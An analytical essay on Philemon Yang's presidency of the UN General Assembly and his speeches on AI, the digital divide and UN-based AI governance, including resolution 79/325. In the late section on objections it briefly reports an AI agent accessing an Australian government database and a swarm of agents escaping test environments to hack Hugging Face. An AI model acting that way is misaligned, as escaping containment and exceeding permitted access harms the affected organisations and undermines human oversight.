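# Philemon Yang on AI, the digital divide and inclusive global governance

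## Yang's office and how AI entered his speeches

Philemon Yang is a Cameroonian politician and diplomat who was president of the United Nations General Assembly from 10 September 2024 to 9 September 2025. Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly. During that year the member states agreed to create two UN bodies on artificial intelligence (AI), an expert panel and a recurring international meeting. In a few short speeches, Yang presented AI as a means of development whose benefits countries share unequally, and the UN as the place where every country can take part in governing it. AI came into his speeches mostly through an agreement on digital technology that the Assembly adopted in his second week in office, and he had not picked it as one of the causes of his presidency.

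Yang trained as a magistrate and has spent most of his career working for the Cameroonian state. According to his official UN biography, *His Excellency Mr. Philemon Yang*, he joined the government in 1975, represented Cameroon in Canada from 1984 to 2004 and was Prime Minister from 2009 to 2019. He also chaired the intergovernmental committee for the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on genetically modified organisms. This is the closest the biography comes to international rules for a new technology. The Assembly's presidency rotates among regional groups, and it was the African states' turn for the 79th session, according to *UNGA 79 President to Foster Unity in Diversity for Sustainable Development* (2024) by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on UN meetings. Yang was the African group's only official candidate, and the Assembly elected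 him by acclamation, without a ballot, on 6 June 2024.

### What a President of the Assembly can do

The President chairs the Assembly for one year, convenes debates and appoints the ambassadors who lead negotiations on a text, known as co-facilitators or co-chairs. The President does not vote; another member of his national delegation votes in his place. The Secretary-General, António Guterres throughout Yang's term, heads the UN's permanent staff, the Secretariat, and the President cannot give that staff orders. The Assembly's resolutions on AI do not bind states.

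In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Yang (2024) described the limits of his role to the African Group on 22 October 2024. He had just named the ambassadors of Austria and Kuwait to lead the talks on Security Council reform, and other pairs to lead other negotiations. He offered them his help but added that "the outcome remains in the hands of Member States". Appointments still give the president real influence, because the people who lead a negotiation usually write its drafts and set its pace. As a candidate, Yang had promised to see processes through by "appointing the right co-facilitators".

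A President also has some freedom to choose subjects. Yang called the meetings he chose his "signature events". These meetings require no vote and oblige no one to act, but they depend more on the individual President than any other part of the presidency does.

### The agreement that put AI on his desk

The Pact for the Future is a wide-ranging political agreement on peace, development, technology and UN reform. Governments adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, after two years of work, mostly before Yang arrived. The Pact has two annexes, the Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact. In October, Yang told the African Group that the Pact was "one of the major legacies of my presidency".

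The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* sets five objectives for digital cooperation. The first is to close digital divides, which are gaps in internet access, devices and digital skills between people or countries. It includes a promise to connect the remaining 2.6 billion people to the internet. The fifth is AI governance. Governments recognised a need for "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries", and promised to help those countries build, use and govern AI systems. The compact covers only "the non-military domain", so it excludes AI weapons.

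Under the fifth objective they made two institutional commitments:

- An Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from many disciplines and a balance of regions, would assess the evidence on AI's impact, risks and opportunities. The Assembly later fixed its size at 40 experts.
- A Global Dialogue on AI Governance would bring governments and other parties together, on the margins of UN conferences that already exist.

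Under the Compact, one body would supply evidence and the other would host discussion, but neither would have the power to license, inspect or forbid anything. Governments asked the President of the Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators during the 79th session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to settle how the bodies would work. That request gave Yang a formal task on AI, regardless of his own interest in the subject. The negotiation took up much of his term, and his successor spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue on 25 September 2025, sixteen days after he left office (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*).

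### From "digital divide" to "artificial intelligence"

Yang was interested in technology as a development issue before the Compact was adopted. The *Vision and Mission Statement of Ambassador Philemon Yang*, his programme as a candidate in April 2024, does not mention AI, but it refers to "the challenges of this digital 21st century" and to great progress in information and communication technologies. It lists the digital divide among many world problems, after hunger and before the arms race. It also calls finance, science and technology matters of "utmost urgency", because without them countries could not carry out the development plans they had already agreed.

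He repeated much of this on 8 May 2024, at the session where candidates for the post answer questions from member states. In *Introductory Remarks of H. E. Mr. Philemon Yang*, Yang (2024) said that the growth of information technology was making both crises and opportunities more global. The digital divide was still on the list, but AI was again absent.

A month later, on 6 June, Yang raised AI when accepting his election. In *Acceptance speech by Ambassador Philemon Yang*, Yang (2024) said that AI was "magnifying not just the opportunities, but also the challenges". He said its speed had led even "the most convinced followers of digitalization" to call for "rigorous regulation" to keep humanity's fate out of "the hands of robots". He considered the worry worth raising before the whole Assembly, but he attributed the call for regulation to others and did not say what the rules should be or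 who should write them. He then turned immediately to inequality between countries and, later, to the lack of money and technology for carrying out what states had agreed.

His main speeches of the following autumn are less stark and do not name AI. In *PGA Remarks at the Opening of the 79th Session* (PGA stands for President of the General Assembly), delivered on 10 September 2024, Yang spoke of prejudice and hate amplified by "new digital tools that bring opportunities but also risk". The risk in that sentence is the spread of hatred, which fits social media at least as well as AI. Later in the speech he praised "revolutions in technology" as a way to speed up progress. Guterres did name AI at the same opening. In *United Nations General Assembly Instrumental to Achieving Peaceful, Just Future*, he asked for solutions that would make technologies like AI "a boon, not a barrier, to human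 progress and equality". He also commended the attention to science and technology in Yang's vision statement.

Yang (2024) again kept to general terms in *PGA Remarks at opening segment-Summit of the Future*, delivered on 22 September, minutes after governments had adopted a text with a chapter on AI. He named the digital divide alongside conflict and climate change, and asked that technologies "always serve the common good of humankind". His line that all nations "regardless of size or wealth, have a seat at the table" was about global institutions in general, though it is easy to read as a statement on AI governance.

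Yang's major addresses over the next weeks also did not mention AI. Closing the Summit on 23 September, he named the Compact without describing its contents (Yang, 2024, *PGA Remarks at the Closing Segment of the Summit of the Future*). On 30 September, at the end of the annual debate among world leaders, he listed the harmful effects of technological and digital change among the worries that delegations had raised (Yang, 2024, *PGA Remarks at the Closing of the High-Level General Debate*). On 31 October, he told students at Tsinghua University in Beijing that the Compact was a "blueprint to harness the rapid digital transformations that define our era" (Yang, 2024, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). Tsinghua is one of China's leading technical universities, so the speech was a natural place to bring up AI. Yang gave at least ten speeches between late October and late November,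 so it is quite possible that he mentioned AI in passing in a minor one.

Yang (2025) raised AI again on 14 January 2025 in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, a briefing to member states on his plans for the rest of the session. He said his efforts on development would be "doomed" unless "we also bridge digital divides". He then said the planned Scientific Panel would help build "a reliable scientific knowledge base, to firmly close the digital divides".

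This is a slightly odd account of the Panel. Governments had asked it to assess evidence about AI, and had addressed internet access, skills and the financing of both elsewhere in the Compact. A report on the risks of AI does not itself provide internet access or training. The most charitable reading is that poorer countries need sound evidence before they can decide what to invest in, though Yang did not say so. IISD (2025) gave the same account of the Panel in its own summary of the briefing, so it was not a transcription error. Whoever drafted the line had linked the new Panel to a concern Yang had held since his candidacy.

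Near the end of the briefing, Yang returned to AI in a different tone, saying that humanity benefits from science, innovation and AI, but "human intelligence is irreplaceable; and human creativity is unfathomable and unlimited". The Compact contains no equivalent statement, and he made no proposal based on it.

Yang's planned events are a better guide to his priorities, and none of them was about AI. They covered peacekeeping in Africa, small arms, the protection of civilians and human dignity in war, child labour, and money for the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that UN members set for 2030. He also promised a dialogue on Africa's development, and cited a UN project there as an example of promoting digitalisation. Three days later Yang (2025) set out his priorities again in a French-language opinion article, which does not mention AI or digital technology. In February, according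 to the Order of Malta's *Briefing with Mr. Philémon Yang* (2025), his three priorities were gender equality, multilingualism and dialogue.

Yang said more about AI between April and July 2025, in speeches on development. The Assembly had created the Scientific Panel by the time he closed the session on 9 September. The prepared text of his farewell, *PGA Remarks, "Closing of the 79th Session"* (2025), includes a short passage on AI in French. In it, Yang credited the Assembly with working to narrow digital divides through an inclusive and transparent process for carrying out the Compact, then welcomed the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

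The passage's place in the speech matters more than its wording. Yang reviewed the year's work under the UN's three traditional headings, peace and security, human rights, and sustainable development. AI came at the end of the third, after development finance, the oceans and a court opinion on climate change. It was unlikely to go under peace and security because the Compact's scope was civilian. It could have gone under human rights, since governments had promised in the same document to respect those rights throughout the life of an AI system. Yang or his staff chose development, as they had in January. A little later in the speech, he described his last signature event, the dialogue on Africa, as having "a focus on digitalisation".

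At the same closing, Guterres listed the issues "close to his heart" that Yang had worked on: child labour, small arms and the laws of war (*Secretary-General Hails Wisdom, Vision, Skill of Outgoing General Assembly President*). He did not mention AI. Farewell tributes leave things out, but this one is consistent with the list of events.

### Whose words these are

The farewell text shows how an office produces such speeches. It has a cover sheet listing "All Teams" as the contact, a word count of 1,498 and repeated cues for a "BRIEF PAUSE". At the close of the previous session, Yang's predecessor, Dennis Francis, told the Assembly that it was too simple to regard the presidency as a "one-person show" and thanked his team, according to the United Nations record.

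Yang also reused passages in different speeches. *PGA Remarks at Special UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly* (Yang, 2024), which he delivered to former Presidents on 21 September 2024, includes the same line about technologies and the common good that he used at the Summit a day later. On 28 October, while Yang was in Seoul, the ambassador of Kyrgyzstan read a speech on his behalf in New York, according to the United Nations' list of his remarks.

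The label "As Delivered", on the January briefing and the opening speech of September 2024, means that the text follows what the speaker said aloud. "As Prepared", on the October speech to the African Group, means that the text is the draft he had beforehand. The Summit speech of 22 September has neither label. The labels do not show who thought of a sentence, and a President who has promised impartiality to 193 governments has good reason to avoid sentences that some of them would dispute.

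The June speech is a partial exception because Yang did not yet hold the office. Cameroon's mission to the UN issued the text, Yang's *Acceptance Speech* (2024), on its own letterhead and marked it "Check against delivery". He therefore made his most anxious remark about AI in these speeches before his UN staff were drafting for him. That may mean it was closer to his own view, or only that different diplomats wrote it. The digital divide is a safer guide to what he cared about, because he raised it in April 2024, while seeking the job, and was still raising it on the day he left.

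## AI as a means of development, and the divide that limits it

Yang made his fullest case for AI between April and July 2025, in four speeches at UN meetings on digital services, science, cooperation among developing countries, and Africa. He never set the argument out in one place, but it has four steps:

1. AI can speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals.
2. People benefit from it only if they have access to it.
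3. Access is unequal, and it is worst in Africa and among women and rural people.
4. Unless countries cooperate, AI will add to the inequality that already exists.

### From vaccination records to AI

Yang stated the case for AI as a means of development most strongly on 24 April, at an event on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments or health records on which public services run. India's ambassador had invited him. In *Remarks by the President of the UN General Assembly*, Yang (2025) said that AI could "unlock many of the solutions" that the world had spent a decade looking for. His example was U-WIN, India's digital vaccination system, which he had seen earlier that year. It lets any registered pregnant woman or child get vaccinated anywhere in the country.

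U-WIN is a good example of what a shared public system can do, but Yang did not say that it uses AI, and a vaccination register can work without it. Most of the examples in his speech of 21 July, which a Vice President of the Assembly read out on his behalf, also do not mention AI and can work without it. Yang imagined a farmer selling produce abroad through an online platform, health workers diagnosing disease with real-time data, and engineers building apps from open data. He also imagined art students learning graphic design in "artificial intelligence classrooms", the only one of these examples that mentions AI.

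Yang treated AI as the newest in a line of digital technologies that began with the internet. This is a reasonable way to talk about development, and it allowed him to use figures on internet access as evidence about who will benefit from AI. The strength of his argument depends on how well internet access predicts who will benefit.

In April, Yang said that digital technologies had not spread as fast as they had developed, and that billions of people "are effectively being left behind". In July, he added that Africa's digital divide affects women and rural communities most, "reinforcing existing inequalities".

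The fourth step came on 7 May, at the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation. In *Remarks by the President of the UN General Assembly*, Yang (2025) described a "stark choice": society could use the potential of these technologies for everyone equally, or "continue to hoard that potential for the advantage of a privileged few". The word "continue" implies that the hoarding has already started, but Yang did not say who was doing it.

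The GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, says people are offline because of the price of devices, weak digital skills and a shortage of useful local content, as allAfrica (2026) reported in November. Hoarding is a poor explanation for these problems, since nobody is withholding the internet from a farmer who cannot afford a phone. The word fits AI itself better. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) reports that Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that investment and technical expertise were concentrated in a few countries and companies.

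Yang came closest to separating the AI divide from the wider digital divide on 28 May 2025, when he spoke to the UN committee on South-South cooperation (the sharing of money, technology and know-how among developing countries). He referred to "closing the divide in Artificial Intelligence" as well as to digital divides in general. He said that AI's benefits must be open to all and that "its development must be inclusive", which goes further than access. He also wanted developing countries to help shape the UN's two new AI bodies.

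### The risks he named

In April, Yang followed his praise of AI with a warning about "myriad risks". He named misinformation and disinformation, cybercrime, and ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Ransomware worried him because it threatens the critical infrastructure behind public services. This concern is relevant to the digital public infrastructure he recommended in the same speech, because a country that moves its health records onto one shared system has more to lose when criminals break into it.

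On 7 May he listed "the rapid growth of Artificial Intelligence" as a concern, alongside misinformation, without saying why. On 28 May he said only that AI had to be "developed and used responsibly". In the July speech he asked Africa to embrace the digital economy "with confidence and care" but named no specific danger from AI.

All the specific risks on this list come from people misusing technology and existed before modern AI. Yang left out biased automated decisions, surveillance, AI's energy use and the market power of the companies that build it. He only hinted at job losses, remarking on 7 May that the internet and mobile phones affect "how – or whether" people work. He also left out the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems, although he had raised something like it in June 2024 with his phrase about "the hands of robots".

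Surveillance and market power matter more to his argument than the other omissions. Surveillance is a risk of the systems he was promoting, since a state that holds everyone's identity, payment and health records can misuse them. His call for governments to uphold human rights law in digital technology would cover this risk in principle. Market power affects who can share AI and on what terms.

### Checking the access figures

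In July, Yang said that 62 percent of Africans were offline in 2024, compared with 32 percent of people worldwide. Both numbers match the estimates at the time from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. ITU's *State of digital development and trends in the Africa region* (2025) put internet use in Africa at 38 percent, the lowest of any ITU region. Yang's office had used the same figure in January, along with 68 percent for the world, in *Turbocharging the Sustainable Development Goals, including through Digitalization*, a one-page UN explainer of his priorities.

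The 62 percent offline figure covers ITU's Africa region, which leaves out Egypt, Algeria, Morocco and other North African countries where more people are online. ITU counts those countries in a separate Arab States region, so its "Africa" is mostly sub-Saharan, and the offline share for the whole continent would be somewhat lower.

Yang said in April that 2.6 billion people worldwide were offline, which was also ITU's estimate at the time. The January explainer put the number at 2.7 billion. After Yang left office, ITU lowered its figure for 2024 to 2.3 billion, as it announced in *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025).

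The later figure for Africa is worse than the one he used. *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (ITU, 2025) put internet use in the region at 36 percent in 2025, two points below the earlier estimate for 2024. The drop probably does not mean that large numbers of Africans went offline, because ITU revises its estimates for past years as new data come in. ITU's latest global figures, published in November 2026, put 6.3 billion people online and 2 billion offline (ITU, 2026).

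| Measure | Yang's figure | ITU's later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| People offline worldwide | 2.6 billion | 2.3 billion for 2024; 2 billion for 2026 |
| Share of the world offline | 32 percent | 29 percent for 2024; 24 percent for 2026 |
| Share of Africa offline | 62 percent | 64 percent for 2025 |

The gap between Africa and the world was 30 percentage points in Yang's figures. It was 38 points in ITU's figures for 2025, using the revised world figure, which makes his case about Africa stronger than he knew.

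His claims about women also hold up. UN News' account of the July meeting, *‘Bet on youth’ to realise Africa’s digital potential, UN deputy chief says*, puts internet use in Africa in 2024 at 34 percent for women and 45 percent for men. *Smartphone gap keeps African women offline* (Malinga, 2026) reports a 2026 GSMA finding that women in sub-Saharan Africa were 26 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet, with a wider gap in rural areas. But the figure Yang gave in April, that nine in ten young women and adolescent girls in low-income countries lack online access, looks too high. ITU estimated that 23 percent of all people in those countries were online in 2025, and young people are usually more connected than their elders.

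The UN (2025) concept note for the July meeting, which Yang's office convened, wrongly described the world's 2.6 billion offline people as "largely in Africa". Africa has about 1.5 billion inhabitants. If 62 percent of them were offline, that would be roughly 900 million people, or a little over a third of the world's offline population.

The other is Yang's statement on 7 May that the digital divide "has grown wider and more entrenched". ITU has found instead that the gaps in basic access between men and women and between urban and rural areas have narrowed worldwide, though 82 percent of urban residents were online in 2026 against 63 percent of rural ones. "Entrenched" is a fair description of the gap between rich and poor countries, since 93 percent of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2026, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. (The low-income figure was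 23 percent a year earlier, but much of such a large jump is probably due to revised data.) Yang's claim fits newer networks better. Between 2025 and 2026, 5G coverage rose from 84 to 86 percent of people in high-income countries and stayed at 4 percent in low-income ones.

### The $600 billion

Yang also said in July that illicit financial flows cost "an estimated 600 billion US dollars annually", and that digital tools could help cut this loss. He was speaking about Africa, and the figure greatly overstates the continent's losses.

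The speech's figure for illicit financial flows is probably rounded from one that the African Development Bank had published two months before. The bank estimated that Africa lost about $587 billion to "financial leakages" in 2022, as allAfrica's *African Economic Outlook 2025* reported. Illicit financial flows made up only about $90 billion of that. Multinational companies shifting profits abroad accounted for another $275 billion, and corruption for $148 billion. If that was the source, whoever drafted the speech mislabelled the total for all leakages as illicit financial flows.

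The smaller figure agrees with the UN's own research. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimated illicit capital flight from Africa at $88.6 billion a year, or 3.7 percent of the continent's GDP, in *Africa could gain $89 billion annually by curbing illicit financial flows* (2020). Its definition covers money whose source, transfer or use is illegal. The UN's Africa office has used the same estimate and counts wasteful public spending separately, according to Africa Renewal, a UN magazine.

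The true amount is hard to know because the people moving the money hide it. One analyst told the German broadcaster DW that the African Union's figure of about $88 billion was probably a severe underestimate. A broader definition that includes profit shifting, much of which is legal, is also defensible. But adding profit shifting and all corruption to the bank's $90 billion gives $513 billion, which still falls short of Yang's number. His number is nearly seven times UNCTAD's, and he did not explain how digital tools would recover any of the money. The concept note mentions using them to collect revenue and manage natural resources better, which is at least plausible.

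### What he proposed

Yang proposed remedies across the four speeches and in a few other appearances. In April he recommended digital public infrastructure that is "accessible, safe, scalable and trustworthy". In May he asked for investment in policy and regulation, and said that South-South cooperation could support "the sharing of resources and infrastructure" for AI. In July he said that African talent must lead, and that young people, "especially entrepreneurs and start-ups", must drive digital growth while governments create the conditions for it.

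Yang spoke repeatedly about skills. In February 2025 he toured the Nairobi technology hub of Equity Group, a Kenyan bank, and stressed the need for a workforce with digital skills (Ngugi, 2025, *UNGA President Yang backs Equity's plan to boost youth innovation*). The need is much larger than such hubs can meet. UN News reported in July that 98 percent of young Africans finish school without basic skills in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

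He also wanted to change how countries pay for development. On 7 May he called the present international financial system an "immense and stubborn impediment to shared success" and supported its reform. In a February 2025 interview, UN News' *Bridging the divide*, he cited the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe after the Second World War, as a model that would need adapting. This may be his most important remedy, because phones, networks, schools and computing centres cost money that indebted governments do not have. He did not attach a sum to it or set aside any part for AI, and the four speeches do not mention the proposals for a global AI fund.

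Timbuktoo, which Yang mentioned in the same interview, was the only programme he named as an answer to Africa's digital divide. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs it to support young technology companies. Yang said it would help African countries develop "digital processes" faster, and that many young Africans would not have the opportunity to develop unless the divide narrowed. According to the technology news site Techpoint Africa, UNDP launched Timbuktoo in January 2024 with a plan to raise $1 billion from public and private institutions and back more than 10,000 startups, and had begun setting up university workshops in 13 African cities.

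After Yang recommended timbuktoo, its startups showed their work around the Assembly's meetings in September 2025. That December, UNDP used *Join the timbuktoo Pan African Incubator Network* (2025) to invite existing African business incubators to become partners. In summer 2026, it sought green technology companies for a programme based in Kenya through its *Call for Applications* (2026), and health technology companies for one in Kigali, Rwanda, through another *CALL FOR APPLICATIONS* (2026). A mining programme was due to take its first group in September 2026 and a new one every three months, according to its own UNDP *Call for Applications*.

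The network of hubs exists and is recruiting, but calls for applications don't show whether it works. That will depend on how much money reaches companies and how many of them survive. More than two years after the launch, UNDP still described the $1 billion and the 10,000 startups as aims for a ten-year period. Timbuktoo also addresses the divide Yang described only indirectly. Its mining programme, for example, requires founders to have a working prototype already, and such founders are not among the 62 percent.

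### What a connection does not provide

The main weakness in Yang's argument is that it starts by substituting internet access for access to AI. A person with a phone and a data plan can use a chatbot, but their country may still lack the computing power to train or run a model, enough text and speech in its own languages to make the model useful, and any say in how a foreign company changes, prices or withdraws it.

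ITU's main indicators cover internet use, traffic, prices, skills, networks and phones. None of them measures AI use or computing power, so a country could do well on all of them and still depend on others for every AI system it uses. Indirect evidence suggests that Africa starts far behind. According to the concept note for Yang's July meeting, the continent has almost a fifth of the world's people but accounts for only 2 percent of its research output, 1.3 percent of its research spending and 0.9 percent of its patents. AI investment seems no more evenly distributed. Guterres said in Shanghai that hundreds of billions of dollars of private money were going into AI while many developing countries received "just a trickle".

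Even ordinary internet use differs widely between countries. In 2026 average monthly data use per mobile broadband subscription was 20 gigabytes in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones. A basic mobile data plan cost 6.1 percent of average income in the least developed countries, about three times the 2 percent that ITU treats as affordable. People who have to ration data will use fewer online services, including AI.

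In Yang's defence, connection and electricity have to come first. A data centre in the capital does nothing for a village without power or phones, and a country with few internet users will struggle to justify the cost of one. A country can also gain from a model without owning it, just as it can have an airline without building aircraft. Karim reported that AI monitoring of fisheries had helped Kiribati, a small Pacific state, recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing. Yang did not make this defence himself, and the four speeches barely mention electricity, apart from a line on the growth of renewable energy.

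The defence is right about priorities for the poorest households. It is less convincing as a guide to the order in which governments should act, because the GSMA's figures show that building networks does not automatically bring people online. Mobile broadband covers 92 percent of Africa's population, but only 28 percent use mobile internet on their own devices. One barrier is the shortage of relevant local content, and AI developers face a similar shortage of training material in African languages. Work on local-language data could therefore help people get online, and there is no good reason to delay it until they are.

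Dependence also has drawbacks that a fishing fine does not make up for. Kanni Wignaraja, who heads UNDP's work in Asia and the Pacific, called gains like Kiribati's "wins within a system the Pacific did not design". She argued that countries should act while the rules of AI are still being written.

Yang's remark about sharing "resources and infrastructure" is the part of his programme that could meet this objection. If he meant that developing countries should pool computing centres, data and trained people, that would address the AI divide directly. But he gave the idea only one sentence and did not say which countries would share what, or who would pay. Few developing countries besides China and India have much AI capacity to share, and countries that relied on Beijing instead of California would still be dependent on others. According to Guterres, more than 20 countries, including China,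 had agreed by July 2026 to contribute to a UN-supported network for building AI capacity in developing countries.

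## The claim that AI governance belongs at the United Nations

Yang made his strongest statement on who should govern AI in his speech on digital public infrastructure on 24 April 2025, when he said that "only at the United Nations can we pursue inclusive governance" of AI development. He did not elaborate. He may have meant that only the UN includes every country, so rules made anywhere else will leave some countries out. Or he may have meant that only the UN should govern AI, and that national laws, regional treaties and smaller groups of states should give way to it.

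The word "inclusive" supports the modest meaning, and so do Yang's other texts. His office's January 2025 UN explainer called the Global Digital Compact an opportunity to advance AI governance in ways that "complement international, regional, national and multi-stakeholder efforts", which implies those efforts will continue. In the April speech itself, he asked technology companies, media and civil society, as well as governments, to "take ownership" of the Compact. On 28 May, he said that developing countries must be "meaningfully involved" in shaping the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which concerns who takes part. He did not ask the UN to license AI models or overrule a national regulator in any of these texts.

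The modest claim could still be wrong if other forums already include most countries, or if a seat at the UN gives poorer countries no real influence.

### Who was left out

The best evidence for Yang's claim was seven months old when he made it. In September 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) reported how many countries had taken part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The Advisory Body, a group of experts convened by the Secretary-General, counted:

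- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second (2024)

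Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven initiatives. Another 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none.

| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
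| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The figure of seven is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven member countries could have been party to all of them. The figure of 118 is more reliable, because it would be the same without the G7 statement. Those 118 countries may still have taken part in other AI governance efforts, since the Advisory Body left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024.

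A smaller forum can also invite more countries. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions at the G7 summit in June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. But the host chooses the guests. The newer groupings are not much broader than the old ones. By August 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and AI supply chains, had 24 signatories. Two years after the Advisory Body's count, the UN was still the only one of these forums that every country could attend by right.

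### Yang's part in resolution 79/325

Yang's main formal act on AI was to appoint the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators of the talks on the two new bodies. He named them in a letter dated 8 November 2024, less than seven weeks after governments adopted the Compact. In December, the ambassadors told member states that he had invited them to work closely with governments and to ensure "the meaningful engagement of all relevant stakeholders" (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2024). They scheduled the first consultation for 17 January 2025.

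From then on, the two ambassadors did most of the work. They published an outline on 28 February, a full draft on 19 March and four revisions between 15 May and 17 July, according to the timeline in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. They were also the only speakers listed for a July press briefing on the talks. Yang's office announced the briefing in the UN General Assembly's *At General Assembly, Member States strive to enhance global governance* (2025).

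One contentious question was whether the new bodies should lead to a further agreement on how to govern AI. The plan became weaker with each of the last three texts:

- In the June draft, the process would end in an Assembly resolution on AI governance.
- In the July draft, governments would negotiate a declaration on "priority areas for international AI governance".
- In the final text, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold consultations on "common understandings", to feed into a review of the Compact.

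Governments made two other late changes to the July draft, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*. The final text requires "due consideration" for experts whom member states nominate, and it allows no more than two Panel members of the same nationality. The first change gave governments more influence over a body whose members are supposed to be independent of them.

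Yang spoke about the Panel and the Dialogue twice while the drafts were circulating, in April and May, and took no side on any of these questions. The result matched his call for developing countries to be involved, but the Compact had already promised regional balance, and the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating group, was pressing for the same thing. In April he described setting up the two bodies as "one of my mandates". This overstated his task, since governments had asked him only to appoint the people who would run the talks. He deserves credit for appointing them quickly and for choosing two people who finished the talks with two weeks of his term left.

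The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel's 40 experts three-year terms. They write a summary report each year that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can set out the evidence but not tell governments what to do. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Both bodies, like the Compact, exclude military AI.

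The Secretariat has to support both bodies from existing resources, and travel help for developing countries depends on voluntary donations. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the bodies when it reviews the Compact at the session that starts in September 2027.

Developing countries were not entirely satisfied. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, was pleased that the text had passed by consensus. The United States forced a vote that morning on a different resolution, which it alone opposed, but it let this one pass without a vote.

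### Three objections

The American position hardened within months. At the Assembly's next session, the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Its delegation warned of a global regime meant to impose "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In February 2026 the United States extended its objections to the UN's civilian AI bodies. An American diplomat told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

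This is wrong about the Panel and the Dialogue, since neither can dictate anything, but it is harder to dismiss as a prediction. The June and July drafts would have led to a negotiated text on AI governance, and in July 2026 Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" (the most advanced AI models). A government that wants no global rules has some reason to distrust a forum whose supporters hope to agree on them.

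Spain's ambassador, one of Yang's two co-facilitators, gave the main reply to the Americans in February, saying that AI creates an interdependence "that demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". An incident later that year supported his point. In September 2026, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Australia's Prime Minister disclosed that an AI agent built by OpenAI, an American company, had accessed a government health statistics database. Even with good laws of its own, Australia has little say over how an American company tests its agents.

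Another objection is that the UN cannot compel the countries and companies that matter most. According to the Scientific Panel's first report, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Every UN member state has a seat in the General Assembly, but its resolutions do not bind either country. The Security Council can bind states, but it has only 15 members, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

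This objection defeats the idea that the UN alone could govern AI, but it does much less to weaken the claim that only the UN includes everyone. It also applies to most of the alternatives, since the Bletchley and Seoul declarations are not binding either. Even the United States, which has authority over most of the leading companies, has chosen not to use it to bind them. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 presidential order that asks AI developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to some models, and that rules out mandatory licensing. Still, unlike the General Assembly, Congress could pass a binding law next year.

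Universal bodies are also slow. Governments promised to create the Panel in September 2024, and its first report came out in July 2026, about 21 months later. In that report, the Panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it doubled three to five times over those 21 months.

National and regional lawmakers also face delays. The European Union recently postponed the main obligations of its AI Act for high-risk systems by 16 months. The Panel has also worked faster since it was created. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Panel had published an account of the incident by the time the Assembly opened in September. But getting 193 governments to agree on a response is much harder than collecting evidence and was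 always likely to take longer, and the Dialogue has only two days a year for it.

### The Panel vote

The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The United States was therefore isolated in its objection, though 72 of the 193 members recorded no position.

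Guterres had picked the 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The list of countries published by IISD (2026) is a fair way to check the Panel against what Yang had asked for in May 2025. The members come from 37 countries. Eight of the 40 are African, and that fifth of the Panel is close to Africa's share of the world's population. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the resolution allows.

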